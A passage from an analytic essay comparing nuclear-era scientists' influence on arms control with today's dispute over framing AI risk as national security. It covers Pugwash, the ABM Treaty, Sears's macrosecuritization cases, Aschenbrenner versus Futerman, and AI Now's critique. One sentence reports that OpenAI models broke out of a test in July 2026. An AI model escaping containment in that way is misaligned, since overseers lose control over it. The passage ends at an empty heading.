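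### The test ban and the price of being heard

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission upheld the removal of Oppenheimer's security clearance. He had opposed the hydrogen bomb at first and made powerful enemies. Rubinson calls the verdict an ultimatum to other scientists. The government still needed them, but it wanted advice that did not challenge nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. By the late 1950s a new group of advisers was willing to leave out their moral objections to nuclear weapons to influence policy.

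Scientists campaigned against nuclear tests because of the fallout. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat calculated that the United States was greatly understating the radioactivity its tests released, and press coverage of his findings increased public anger. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling collected the signatures of 2,000 American scientists in two weeks for an appeal to end testing.

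President Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as sharing civilian nuclear technology. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, concludes that protest in the United States and abroad made his administration give top priority to the question of ending nuclear tests. Knopf also finds that protesters had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground, so weapons designers could continue testing.

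Rubinson's dissertation, *Containing science*, describes how the US government kept scientific critics in check throughout the Cold War. It questioned the loyalty of some who made moral arguments. When critics kept to technical arguments, it promoted scientists who made equally technical arguments for the other side. Accepting deterrence got scientists a hearing but didn't guarantee that they would win. People who rejected deterrence also had influence, since Pauling and the protesters helped put testing on the agenda.

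If the same pattern holds for AI, officials would listen only to researchers who accept that their country must stay ahead. They would consult those researchers about how to test and guard powerful models, but not about whether companies should build them.

### How a shared danger became each side's interest

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the idea behind the ABM Treaty to American experts in the 1950s. The idea was that deterrence is stable if neither side would want to strike first, even in a crisis. At RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, Albert Wohlstetter studied how a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles before the US could use them. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer, directed the staff of a government study of defence in 1957, which convinced him that no amount of defence could protect Americans in a nuclear war if the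 Soviet Union kept matching American efforts. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out how two nervous opponents could make each other safer.

Adler calls these experts an aggregation of factions that found common ground against their rivals. Some scientists who favoured disarmament also joined, accepting arms control as a temporary measure. Their example suggests that an epistemic community can be effective without much unity, which is encouraging for AI safety researchers, who also disagree among themselves.

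The group then gained readers and government posts. The journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control in 1960, and the first 20,000 copies of the book version sold out. When John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, he made Wiesner his science adviser, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recruited analysts from RAND.

To see the argument against missile defence, suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each and one builds a defence that can stop 300. Against a full attack the defence is nearly useless, because 700 warheads get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 800 of the other side's warheads, only 200 are left for retaliation, and the defence might stop them all. In a crisis the owner is therefore tempted to strike, and the other country, knowing this, is tempted to strike even sooner. In peacetime the other country's cheapest answer is to build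 more warheads, which leaves the owner no safer despite the money it spent on the defence.

The scientists had begun with a danger to everyone, but an American general could accept this argument purely for America's sake, without caring about humanity or trusting a rival. Many generals still found it odd because it implied that Soviet missiles should be safe from attack too. If vulnerable forces made the United States quick to fire, they would do the same to the Soviet Union.

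A Soviet official could likewise reason that a Soviet missile defence would provoke the Americans into building more missiles, while an American one would threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate. According to Adler, the Soviets also wanted a treaty because they believed the Americans were ahead in technology, sought official recognition as equals of the United States, and hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy. The Baruch Plan had required Moscow to give up its chance of a bomb while the United States still had one. The ABM Treaty required both countries to give up the same thing at the same time, and each could see a benefit even if it assumed the worst about the other.

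To make the same argument about AI, researchers would have to show a government that its own hasty development endangers it even if it wins the race. That is harder to show than in the missile case, because officials would have to accept a disputed forecast of how AI systems behave.

### Carrying the argument to Moscow

The main channel to Moscow began with the Pugwash conferences, which organisers of today's dialogues between Western and Chinese AI scientists take as a model. The first conference met in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with 22 scientists, four of them Soviet. In *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, Kraft and Sachse (2020) describe how carefully the organisers managed their image. They were wary of the word "peace" because Western governments associated it with Soviet propaganda, and they invited Western scientists from both left and right,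 including some with government ties. Adler called Pugwash a "switchboard" because it let people make and maintain connections.

Large conferences weren't enough on their own. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) stresses the role of a smaller US-Soviet study group that grew out of the 1960 conference in Moscow. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led the American side. In this group, the Americans could make their argument repeatedly and frame it in terms of Soviet interests, which writers in American journals had no reason to do.

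There is good evidence that they changed Soviet scientists' minds. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the case against missile defence. Later that year he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who knew him before and after credited informal meetings in between. Rani takes much of this from Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a study based on Russian archives and interviews.

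The evidence that Soviet scientists then influenced their own leaders is weaker. They had personal and institutional ties to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and to his prime minister, Alexei Kosygin. Political leaders also noticed when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a Pugwash conference in 1967. But there is very little direct evidence of scientists appealing to the leaders. Officials also made the argument against missile defence. In June 1967 McNamara put it to Kosygin in person at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, and Kosygin rejected the idea that a country should not defend itself. A year later the Soviet government agreed to talks covering defensive missiles, but the timing doesn't show whether scientists, diplomats or engineers were responsible for the change.

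The treaty limited each country to two defended sites, later reduced to one, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Kubbig considers the treaty a historic success for the scientists, while Rani thinks it improved relations but did little directly to slow the arms race. The Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly, and neither country had been about to build a defence against a full-scale attack.

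The historian Benjamin Wilson doubts that the American experts restrained the arms race at all. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he says that strategists wanted to protect retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability, and often used the theory to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. Many of the experts had ties to weapons contractors and military institutions, and they consistently argued for more research on better weapons. They also argued hard against disarmament, saying that the first country to rearm would gain a dangerous advantage.

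Wilson's account helps explain why Washington adopted this idea rather than a more radical one. His account fits the ABM Treaty less well, since it stopped both countries from buying a nationwide defence, though it left room for research. His argument is most relevant to how security framing changes a cause. Once the problem was defined as an unstable balance of weapons, the remedy was a better balance, and eliminating the weapons came to look reckless.

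### Gorbachev's advisers, 1985 to 1991

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete" with a new defence, later known as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or Star Wars. A committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. They recalled that American physicists had helped persuade senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences were futile and would feed an arms race, and they asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. The federation replied that they had not, according to von Hippel (2013), who chaired it. The letter supports the earlier claim that the Americans had been persuasive, though the Soviet scientists had an obvious reason to say so in 1983.

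The committee's chairman, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, was already a Soviet insider. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), he had advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on advanced weapons and, around 1980, helped review a Soviet proposal for orbiting interceptors, which the reviewers found too costly and vulnerable. He also belonged to Mikhail Gorbachev's circle before Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985.

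Velikhov's colleagues recommended that Moscow answer SDI with cheap countermeasures instead of copying it. Gorbachev adopted their view, calling missile defence "sheer fantasy" in a September 1985 interview, and over the next two years the government phased out most of the equivalent Soviet programmes he had inherited.

The history of nuclear testing shows why access to the leader mattered. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in July 1985, and American officials objected that nobody could verify the halt. Velikhov then invited an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to install seismic equipment at the main Soviet test site. Many in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, disliked the idea. When Gorbachev asked whether it should go ahead, Velikhov told him, by his own later account, that the Americans had already arrived, and the monitoring continued.

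American scientists who wanted to end nuclear testing could approach Congress, the press and several agencies, but they had to persuade many more people than their Soviet counterparts did. The Reagan and first Bush administrations resisted. In 1992 Congress attached strict limits on testing to a funding bill, and President Bush chose not to veto it just before an election. The next year the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, met outside physicists and the heads of the weapons laboratories and decided that the few tests still allowed were unnecessary. Gorbachev's decision to halt Soviet testing had come much faster but was easier to undo, and testing resumed in 1987.

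Evangelista (1995) found a similar contrast within the Soviet Union. After the political system opened up in 1989, supporters of disarmament were freer to promote their policies but less effective at getting the state to carry them out. Outsiders have few ways to influence policy in a centralised state, but a leader they convince can overrule most opponents. In an open system, the opponents can lobby too. Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, argues that a country's domestic structure affects which foreign ideas become policy. Jeffrey Checkel, writing on Gorbachev's foreign policy, adds that experts in Soviet research institutes had developed new ideas for years before a leader who wanted such ideas gave the experts a chance to influence policy.

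Soviet scientists struggled to enter policy debates because the state chose who could speak. In the early Pugwash years, it tried to decide which scientists went abroad and what they said there, and a delegate who disagreed too openly risked losing his place. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, spent nearly seven years in internal exile for his dissent. Few people knew more about nuclear weapons, but he could not take part in the debate until Gorbachev let him return in December 1986.

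Sakharov may have influenced Gorbachev's decision on missile cuts, but the timing doesn't prove it. Gorbachev had been refusing deep cuts unless Reagan restrained SDI. In February 1987 Sakharov argued publicly that SDI would never work and that Gorbachev should take the cuts anyway. The Soviet leadership endorsed this view two weeks later (von Hippel 2017), and in December the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. But Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, had also given this advice in a memo that February, and Congress had by then limited SDI to research, which made it less threatening.

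Gorbachev seems to have been ahead of the experts on conventional forces. In October 1987 von Hippel and three European analysts wrote to him proposing smaller and more defensive armies, and he replied that this was close to his own thinking. The following September an American group suggested that he withdraw 1,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, and two months later he announced a cut of 5,000. Von Hippel knew at the time that Soviet reformers were using him to show foreign support for what they already wanted.

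### Rival explanations and the limits of the archives

One rival explanation for the ABM Treaty is that the Soviet arsenal had grown to rough equality with the American one, so Moscow could bargain without fearing that a treaty would lock in an American lead. This helps explain the timing, but it is less helpful in explaining why the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences, when equality could have led to a treaty on offensive missiles alone. Risse-Kappen similarly argues that the standard theories of international politics can't account for the specific content of the change in Soviet policy in the 1980s, and that some of it came from Western thinkers.

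But the content of the ABM Treaty may have a simpler explanation. Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted an arms control achievement, and if Soviet engineers had already told them that missile defence wouldn't work, they had almost nothing to lose by giving it up. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that the leaders were still hopeful about the technology and the scientists' warnings were decisive.

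Public protest had its greatest effect on whether governments held talks at all. In the 1980s a mass movement called for the superpowers to freeze their arsenals. Knopf finds that the movement pushed the Reagan administration into talks earlier than planned, though the freeze never became policy. His research concentrates on the United States, so it offers little evidence about why Moscow changed.

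The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that leaders were pursuing their own aims, because a leader who already agreed with an adviser leaves much the same records as one the adviser persuaded. The best evidence against this explanation is a leader who changes position after receiving advice. Gorbachev's 1987 reversal on SDI is an example, but his tank cuts are not.

Rubinson's dissertation concludes that the US government consistently defeated scientists' dissent and that the Cold War ended on terms unrelated to them. Evangelista concludes that activists and scientists working across borders were at times crucial to Soviet policy. Much of this disagreement arises because they mainly studied different governments, and the same scientists could fail to sway US policy but still influence Soviet policy.

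The archives don't show whether Soviet officials believed the stability argument. According to *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, notes of a 1994 conversation published by Russian Peace and Democracy, Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than he might have hoped. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) add in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that many relevant papers remain classified and that informal contacts are hard to assess. Soviet officials used the argument in public and in private talks with the Americans, so they had certainly learned it, but they may have repeated it only because their negotiating partners preferred it.

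The evidence that scientists influenced policy is stronger for the 1980s than for the 1970s because it includes letters, published reports and detailed memoirs, but much of it comes from participants. Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, wrote that Soviet scientists had persuaded their leaders to play down missile defence in both decades. He was well placed to know, but he was one of those scientists and so not a neutral source. For the 1970s, historians still lack a good record of what advice Brezhnev received before the talks and how he responded.

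## Comparing global dangers, and the dispute over AI

The nuclear scientists' record covers only one technology, so it can't show whether governments usually put the nation before humanity or did so only with nuclear weapons. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, compared ten dangers to find out. He defended the resulting dissertation in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), and died the following March before he could turn it into a book.

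### Sears's ten dangers

Sears asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against dangers that could end civilisation. He called this macrosecuritization failure. It happens when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on a subject describes it as a threat to humanity's existence and proposes extraordinary measures to survive it, but states don't do enough to "reduce or neutralize the danger".

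Four of his ten cases concern nuclear weapons: the proposals for international control of atomic energy, the effort to stop more countries getting the bomb, the warnings about nuclear winter (the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities could cause), and the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons. The others are biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, the later idea of a climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI. Sears studied three cases closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards.

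He counted nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter as at least partial successes. He concluded that the result depended on whether the great powers reached a consensus or treated the issue as part of their rivalry. Each case had two competing accounts: humanity needed protection from the danger itself through mutual restraint, or the nation needed protection from a rival by staying ahead. Which account prevailed depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups could influence the government, and what leaders believed about the threats; attempts failed when leaders feared the other side more than the danger.

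### Does rivalry explain the failures?

Part of this result is circular. Sears counts an inadequate response as part of failure, so it can't also be evidence that failure is dangerous. "Consensus" raises a similar problem if it means that the great powers agreed on the need for extraordinary action, because that agreement is almost the same as the outcome it is supposed to explain. An analyst could avoid this by measuring rivalry separately, for example from military spending and diplomatic crises in the preceding years, and checking whether it predicts what states did.

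Even this rough check counts against the simplest version of the theory. All four partial successes date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were open rivals. Most of the failed efforts on climate and biodiversity came later, when the great powers were on better terms. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023) asks why the list omits the limits on missile defence, which he considers an excellent example of great powers cooperating. Rivalry in general clearly doesn't prevent agreement. Sears could answer that agreement depends on whether rivals see a particular danger as part of their contest, but that is much harder to establish before the outcome is known.

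Rivalry may also cause both the national framing and the failure. Leaders who already distrust another country will tend both to call a new weapon a national matter and to refuse to limit it, so the framing itself may have no effect. To show that it does, a researcher would need something like a government that changed how it described a danger while the rivalry stayed the same.

A simpler explanation is that governments give up what they can do without. The verdicts in this table are Sears's, and the last column is a rough estimate of what the great powers would have had to give up to act.

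| Danger | Verdict | Cost of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic energy | Failure | High: the US monopoly, and the Soviet chance of a bomb |
| Nuclear proliferation | Partial success | Low: they kept their own arsenals |
| Biological weapons | Partial success | Low: they had nuclear weapons |
| Ozone hole | Partial success | Modest: industry could replace the chemicals |
| Nuclear winter | Partial success | High: deep cuts in arsenals |
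| Global warming and climate emergency | Failure | High: most of their energy came from fossil fuels |
| Nuclear prohibition | Failure | High: their whole arsenals |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | High: limits on farming, fishing and building |
| AI | Failure | High: economic and military gains |

The size of the sacrifice asked of governments matches the verdict in every case except the nuclear winter warnings, and the arsenal cuts of the late 1980s had several causes besides those warnings. The match is only suggestive, because anyone who fills in the last column already knows the outcomes. The ten cases also aren't independent, since four involve the same technology and two involve the climate. But the size of the sacrifice could also explain the national framing, because a government that badly wants to keep a technology has a strong reason to call it vital to the nation.

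Another explanation is timing. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) develops Sears's ideas through the history of the nuclear bomb, and *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* summarises the argument. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded that it needed extraordinary measures, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people saw the danger, states had organised their defences around the bomb, which made it hard to give up. Many people also believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make one far worse if deterrence failed. Because that failure looks unlikely in any one year, each government can leave the problem to the next.

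AI could follow the same path if each new model brings large profits and only a small chance of disaster. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also think that how officials see time matters. They find that policymakers tend to "eternalize" the threats of nuclear weapons and climate change, or treat them as permanent conditions.

Sears's verdict on AI is out of date. He finished weeks before ChatGPT's release and a year before the Bletchley Park summit, so he was judging a period when few governments had seriously considered the danger.

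### A national decision against biological weapons

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, through a defence review. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for the review in April. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, reports that he expected criticism of the country's chemical and biological programmes. National Security Council staff found that the United States had no coherent policy on either kind of weapon, and set out to write one that could guide both military doctrine and arms control talks.

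The White House meeting on 30 October to discuss the options included officials from the State and Defense departments, the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the government's arms control and science offices, according to the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, then briefed President Nixon on the need for a policy that suited both national security and arms control.

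In November Nixon renounced biological weapons entirely and limited future research to defence, but he did not give up chemical weapons. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* ruled out using them first but kept them to deter other countries and to retaliate. The contrast is informative because the same officials reviewed both weapons in the same months. A likely reason is that a nuclear-armed country had little use for germs, which are hard to control and which poorer countries could also make, while a stock of gas might stop an enemy from using its own.

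The public explanation focused less on national interests. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, said that germ warfare could cause global epidemics and harm future generations, and that mankind already held too many of "the seeds of its own destruction". The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) summarises a case study that attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. The episode therefore doesn't prove that a national argument was enough by itself, but it does show that a security bureaucracy can recommend restraint and that a president can argue for both the nation and humanity.

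The convention looks less like a success because, as Belfield points out, the Soviet Union later cheated and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The American decision, by contrast, did not depend on anyone else's agreement. Only Canada had supported the British draft of the convention before Nixon endorsed it.

Sears treated the national and human accounts as competing. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, shares his concern for humanity's survival but argues that efforts to protect humanity from nuclear war will succeed only if states come to see them as serving their own national security. The 1969 decision fits Lewis-Jones's view better than Sears's.

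### HIV/AIDS and the money that followed

HIV/AIDS is a useful comparison because it became a security issue without an enemy. In January 2000 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on a health problem, AIDS in Africa, and in July it passed a resolution that dealt mainly with infection among peacekeepers. The Clinton administration declared the epidemic a threat to American national security the same year. In 2003 President George W. Bush announced a five-year, $15 billion AIDS programme. Jeremy Shiffman and colleagues, who study global health policy, calculated that the share of donors' health aid going to AIDS rose from about a twentieth in 1998 to nearly half in 2007.

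The security label probably helped to get leaders' attention, but it explains the funding less well. The largest sum came three years after the security argument, through Bush's programme, which he defended on moral grounds as "a work of mercy". By then, drug prices had fallen sharply, and activists and churches had campaigned for treatment.

The political scientist Stefan Elbe warned in 2006 that calling AIDS a security threat could move the work from civil society to armies and intelligence services, favour soldiers over other patients, and make people with HIV look like the threat. Much of the new money nevertheless paid for treating civilians. Priorities changed more clearly within health aid, where funding for AIDS grew much faster than funding for basic health systems. Total health aid was growing too, so other programmes could receive a smaller share without losing money. Work on AI's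 social harms could lose share in the same way, and an analyst who checked only whether its budget had fallen would miss the change.

### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the future of AI. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years. This would cause an "intelligence explosion", a rapid series of improvements leading to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He called superintelligence a matter of national security and wrote that the United States "must win". He expected the government to take charge of building it, in an effort he called "the Project", and wanted much tighter security against spies.

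Safety was part of his argument for winning. He thought a lead of one or two years would let the United States spend an extra six months making its systems safe at the most dangerous stage, which a lead of one or two months would not allow. He also believed that the technical problem of controlling such systems could be solved, perhaps within months, but a two-year lead would do little to reassure someone who thinks the problem needs decades.

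Gideon Futerman, who works on existential risk, replied that Aschenbrenner was repeating the pattern Sears had found in the failures. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the risk that AI poses to humanity, while three referred to a race with China.

These counts show little more than emphasis. An essay written to influence Washington will mention the nation often, and the counts would miss a passage about human survival that used other words. The scenario that Aschenbrenner said worried him most is better evidence, because the danger in it comes from China or another adversary stealing the crucial model just before the intelligence explosion.

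Futerman's more important objection is that a government may find it very hard to use its lead to work on safety once it treats AI as a national security matter. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed, and in the Cold War Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. Officials who believe that survival depends on staying ahead have trouble recognizing that they are ahead, and even more trouble slowing down. Futerman also complained that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in a few words and then used the need to race as a reason not to pause.

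Superintelligence might also make a first strike more likely. Aschenbrenner thought it could overcome nuclear deterrence, so a country might attack a rival that was close to building it. This gave Futerman hope for an agreement. If neither country can expect to win the race peacefully, each has a selfish reason to give it up, and a bargain should be easier than in 1946 because nobody has superintelligence yet.

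Others have made this argument from American interests alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race to superintelligence as self-defeating, because foreign spies could steal the leading model and a country falling behind could feel justified in attacking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an arms race could end with humanity losing control of AI. Even *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which assumes that states must protect their relative power, says that seeking economic and military dominance through AI is destabilising. National security reasoning therefore doesn't automatically favour a race.

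### Whether another audience exists

Several of Futerman's readers doubted that he had a realistic alternative. One expected Republicans to win in 2024, thought they associated AI safety with the left, and believed that perhaps only national security officials could change their minds. Futerman answered that doubting a global appeal would work is no reason to support a worse approach.

Later events partly support the reader's view. The Trump administration scrapped its predecessor's measures on advanced AI, then acted in June 2026 when the problem was hacking. But both men worried more about other dangers than about hacking by criminals and foreign states. A security audience may listen to warnings about AI but take in only the part that concerns enemies.

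The appeal to humanity also has problems. Hobson and Corry, who admire Sears's work, ask who gets to decide what humanity needs. They fear that a few powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's, and note that one proposal for preventing catastrophes leads to surveillance of the whole planet. Futerman's preferred framing could therefore also justify emergency powers, in humanity's name.

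The two sides are closest on protecting model weights, because doing so keeps the weights from terrorists as well as rival states. Futerman accepts that such security is useful but thinks governments could require it through ordinary politics.

The historical cases support Futerman's doubts about the Project better than his general claim that national framing defeats safety. The renunciation of biological weapons and the limits on missile defence show that governments will accept restraint for national reasons when they lose little by it or when it binds a rival equally. Guarding model weights meets that condition because it protects the lead as well as the public. Slowing the development of such a valuable technology does not, and none of Sears's partial successes required the great powers to give up anything comparable.

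That hurts the prospects for a negotiated pause under either framing. It is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on the winner voluntarily giving up part of its lead.

### AI Now's charge about military standards

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI, alleges instead that talk of arms races and extinction has already lowered safety standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) direct this accusation at both AI companies and "AI safety" organisations, and focus mainly on military uses.

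Khlaaf and West use nuclear engineering as their standard of comparison. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found the field of technological risk analysis. He thought engineers should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers now use similar thresholds for many critical systems. The strictest of the usual levels allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and West argue that rivalry with China is no excuse for abandoning such limits, because Starr's generation was able to set them during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

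Khlaaf and West say that AI developers have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but changed its meaning. A "safety case" used to be an argument, backed by evidence, that a system was acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers started with a threshold and tried to show that the system met it. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses a safety case to help set the threshold. Evaluations of what a model can do in general have also replaced tests of whether it fails at a specific job. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, and Khlaaf and West think approving a general-purpose model for selecting military targets would make no more sense than approving vehicles in general.

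Their example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate such models for defence. It chose general capability evaluations over traditional safety methods, and its work ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation. Meanwhile, the Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and were not recommended for operational use.

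Khlaaf and West are persuasive about the gap in testing, since a commander can't learn from a high score on a general test how often a system will mistake a school for a barracks. Their account of who caused the gap is weaker. The Pentagon's wish to move fast is enough to explain Task Force Lima's choice, without any fear of extinction. Khlaaf and West also cite Vice President JD Vance's remark that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and argue that safety researchers had made the word "safety" easy to dismiss by detaching it from engineering. But Vance was rejecting the researchers' concerns, which makes him a poor example of their influence.

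The best reply is that fear of catastrophe and enthusiasm for a race are separate positions. Aschenbrenner holds both, so the charge fits him fairly well. It doesn't fit *The Manhattan Trap* or *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, where the danger of catastrophe is a reason not to race. The nuclear comparison also makes the Cold War look better than it was. While engineers were working out limits for power stations, the US government was exposing people to fallout from its weapons tests.

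Older safety methods may also not be enough for systems whose abilities nobody fully knows. Khlaaf and West regard claims about what models might do autonomously as speculative, but that view became harder to maintain after OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026. A traditional hazard analysis might have found the open route to the internet, but the engineers would also have needed to know how good the models were at hacking to judge whether they could use it. Capability evaluations measure that skill, and Khlaaf and West allow that combining them with systematic safety thinking can be constructive.

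## Studies of the network: researchers, funders and advisers

Khlaaf and West's charge holds only if officials listen to AI safety organisations. Academic studies, personnel and funding records, and participants' accounts describe how these organisations recruit people and reach governments. These sources are good evidence of who had access, but they seldom show whether anyone changed their mind.

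### How the network recruits

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of technology, began looking at AI safety in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to see what the money would do for a small, tightly knit community. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt in 2022, but the community kept growing.

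She and her colleagues published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in 2024. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations. The study examines four practices that spread the community's beliefs:

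1. Web forums and career advice draw in newcomers. The study opens with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, finds the forums and ends up building language models at a technology company.
2. Forecasters estimate when powerful AI will arrive, which attaches a date to a speculative danger.
3. Researchers write papers on how to make AI safer, and many of these papers circulate on the same forums.
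4. Prize competitions offer money for work on problems that the community has chosen.

Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, so an official can hear the same ideas from several sources. Ahmed told Hendrix that she wanted to record this period before people accepted the community's ideas as mainstream and forgot that there had been alternatives. Uniform thinking would also weaken the community's advice. If five advisers learned about AI from the same forums and depend on the same funders, a minister learns little more from their agreement than from one adviser's opinion.

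*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) offers some indirect support for this concern. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems' goals acceptable to people), nine discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it. Still, a field that rarely checks its own results could easily repeat a shared mistake.

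The community has never agreed on what loss of control means, however, which suggests that its members don't all think alike. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes the field as having broadened in response to such criticism to include, for example, the study of whole systems and the people who run them. Funding is also an imperfect guide to what researchers believe. Ahmed noticed that some professors took Bankman-Fried's grants to get out of a term's teaching and never asked what the donor wanted.

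### An early judgment

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, used five conditions from the political scientist Mai'a Cross to ask whether AI researchers had what an epistemic community needs to persuade governments. He defined the AI community broadly, including campaigners against biased software and autonomous weapons as well as people worried about catastrophe. He belonged to this community himself, as he worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. The last column of the table compares his judgment with later events.

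| Condition for influence | Belfield's view in 2020 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Met, though novelty would fade | Still met, because new abilities such as hacking keep raising new questions |
| Experts can reach decision makers | Met | Met in Congress and some agencies, but the president rejects the main warning |
| Trusted numbers exist, and the experts' goals suit existing institutions | Largely met | Stronger, because governments now test models |
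| The decision is at an early or technical stage | Met, but likely to weaken | Weaker, because party leaders argue about AI in public |
| The experts are credible and more united than their opponents | Fairly well met, future unclear | Mixed: many share the alarm but disagree about remedies and about working for AI companies |

Belfield expected the window of influence to shrink but not close, and this prediction has held up fairly well. He also foresaw that technical breakthroughs might keep creating new policy problems. He illustrated his framework mainly with campaigns that had achieved something, so his evidence was weaker than the framework itself. Even the campaign against autonomous weapons, one of his main examples, had put the issue on the United Nations' agenda but had not won a ban.

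### Open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. Signing a letter takes almost no effort, so letters are the easiest way to seek attention, though a company head who signs risks inviting regulation.

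The laboratories didn't pause. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, concluded that the March letter won headlines but did nothing to slow AI down. He still saw the community's influence in a bipartisan group of senators' plan for AI policy, which had a section on guarding against risks. If he is right, the letters had modest success in setting the agenda but failed to win the policy they asked for. Even that success is uncertain. The White House called in the heads of AI companies six weeks after the March letter, but ChatGPT's popularity gave it ample reason to do so anyway.

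Officials could also borrow the letters' vocabulary to argue for attention to social harms. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, recalls that Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at Britain's AI summit in November 2023 about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and asked whether that was not "existential for her".

### A commissioned report

The State Department hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on AI, in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, so someone in the department was interested before the chatbot became famous. Gladstone's staff spoke to more than 200 people, including employees of leading AI companies, and published their findings in March 2024. They presented both weaponised AI and loss of control as threats to national security, and proposed a legal limit on the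 computing power used to train a model.

The insiders' worries got the most attention. The hosts of the philosophy podcast Overthink, in *Episode 101*, found it especially telling that the concerns came from people in the industry. But the report carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the government's views, and Congress did not enact the limit. A government can pay for advice to learn what experts think without committing to act on it.

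### Fellowships and think tanks

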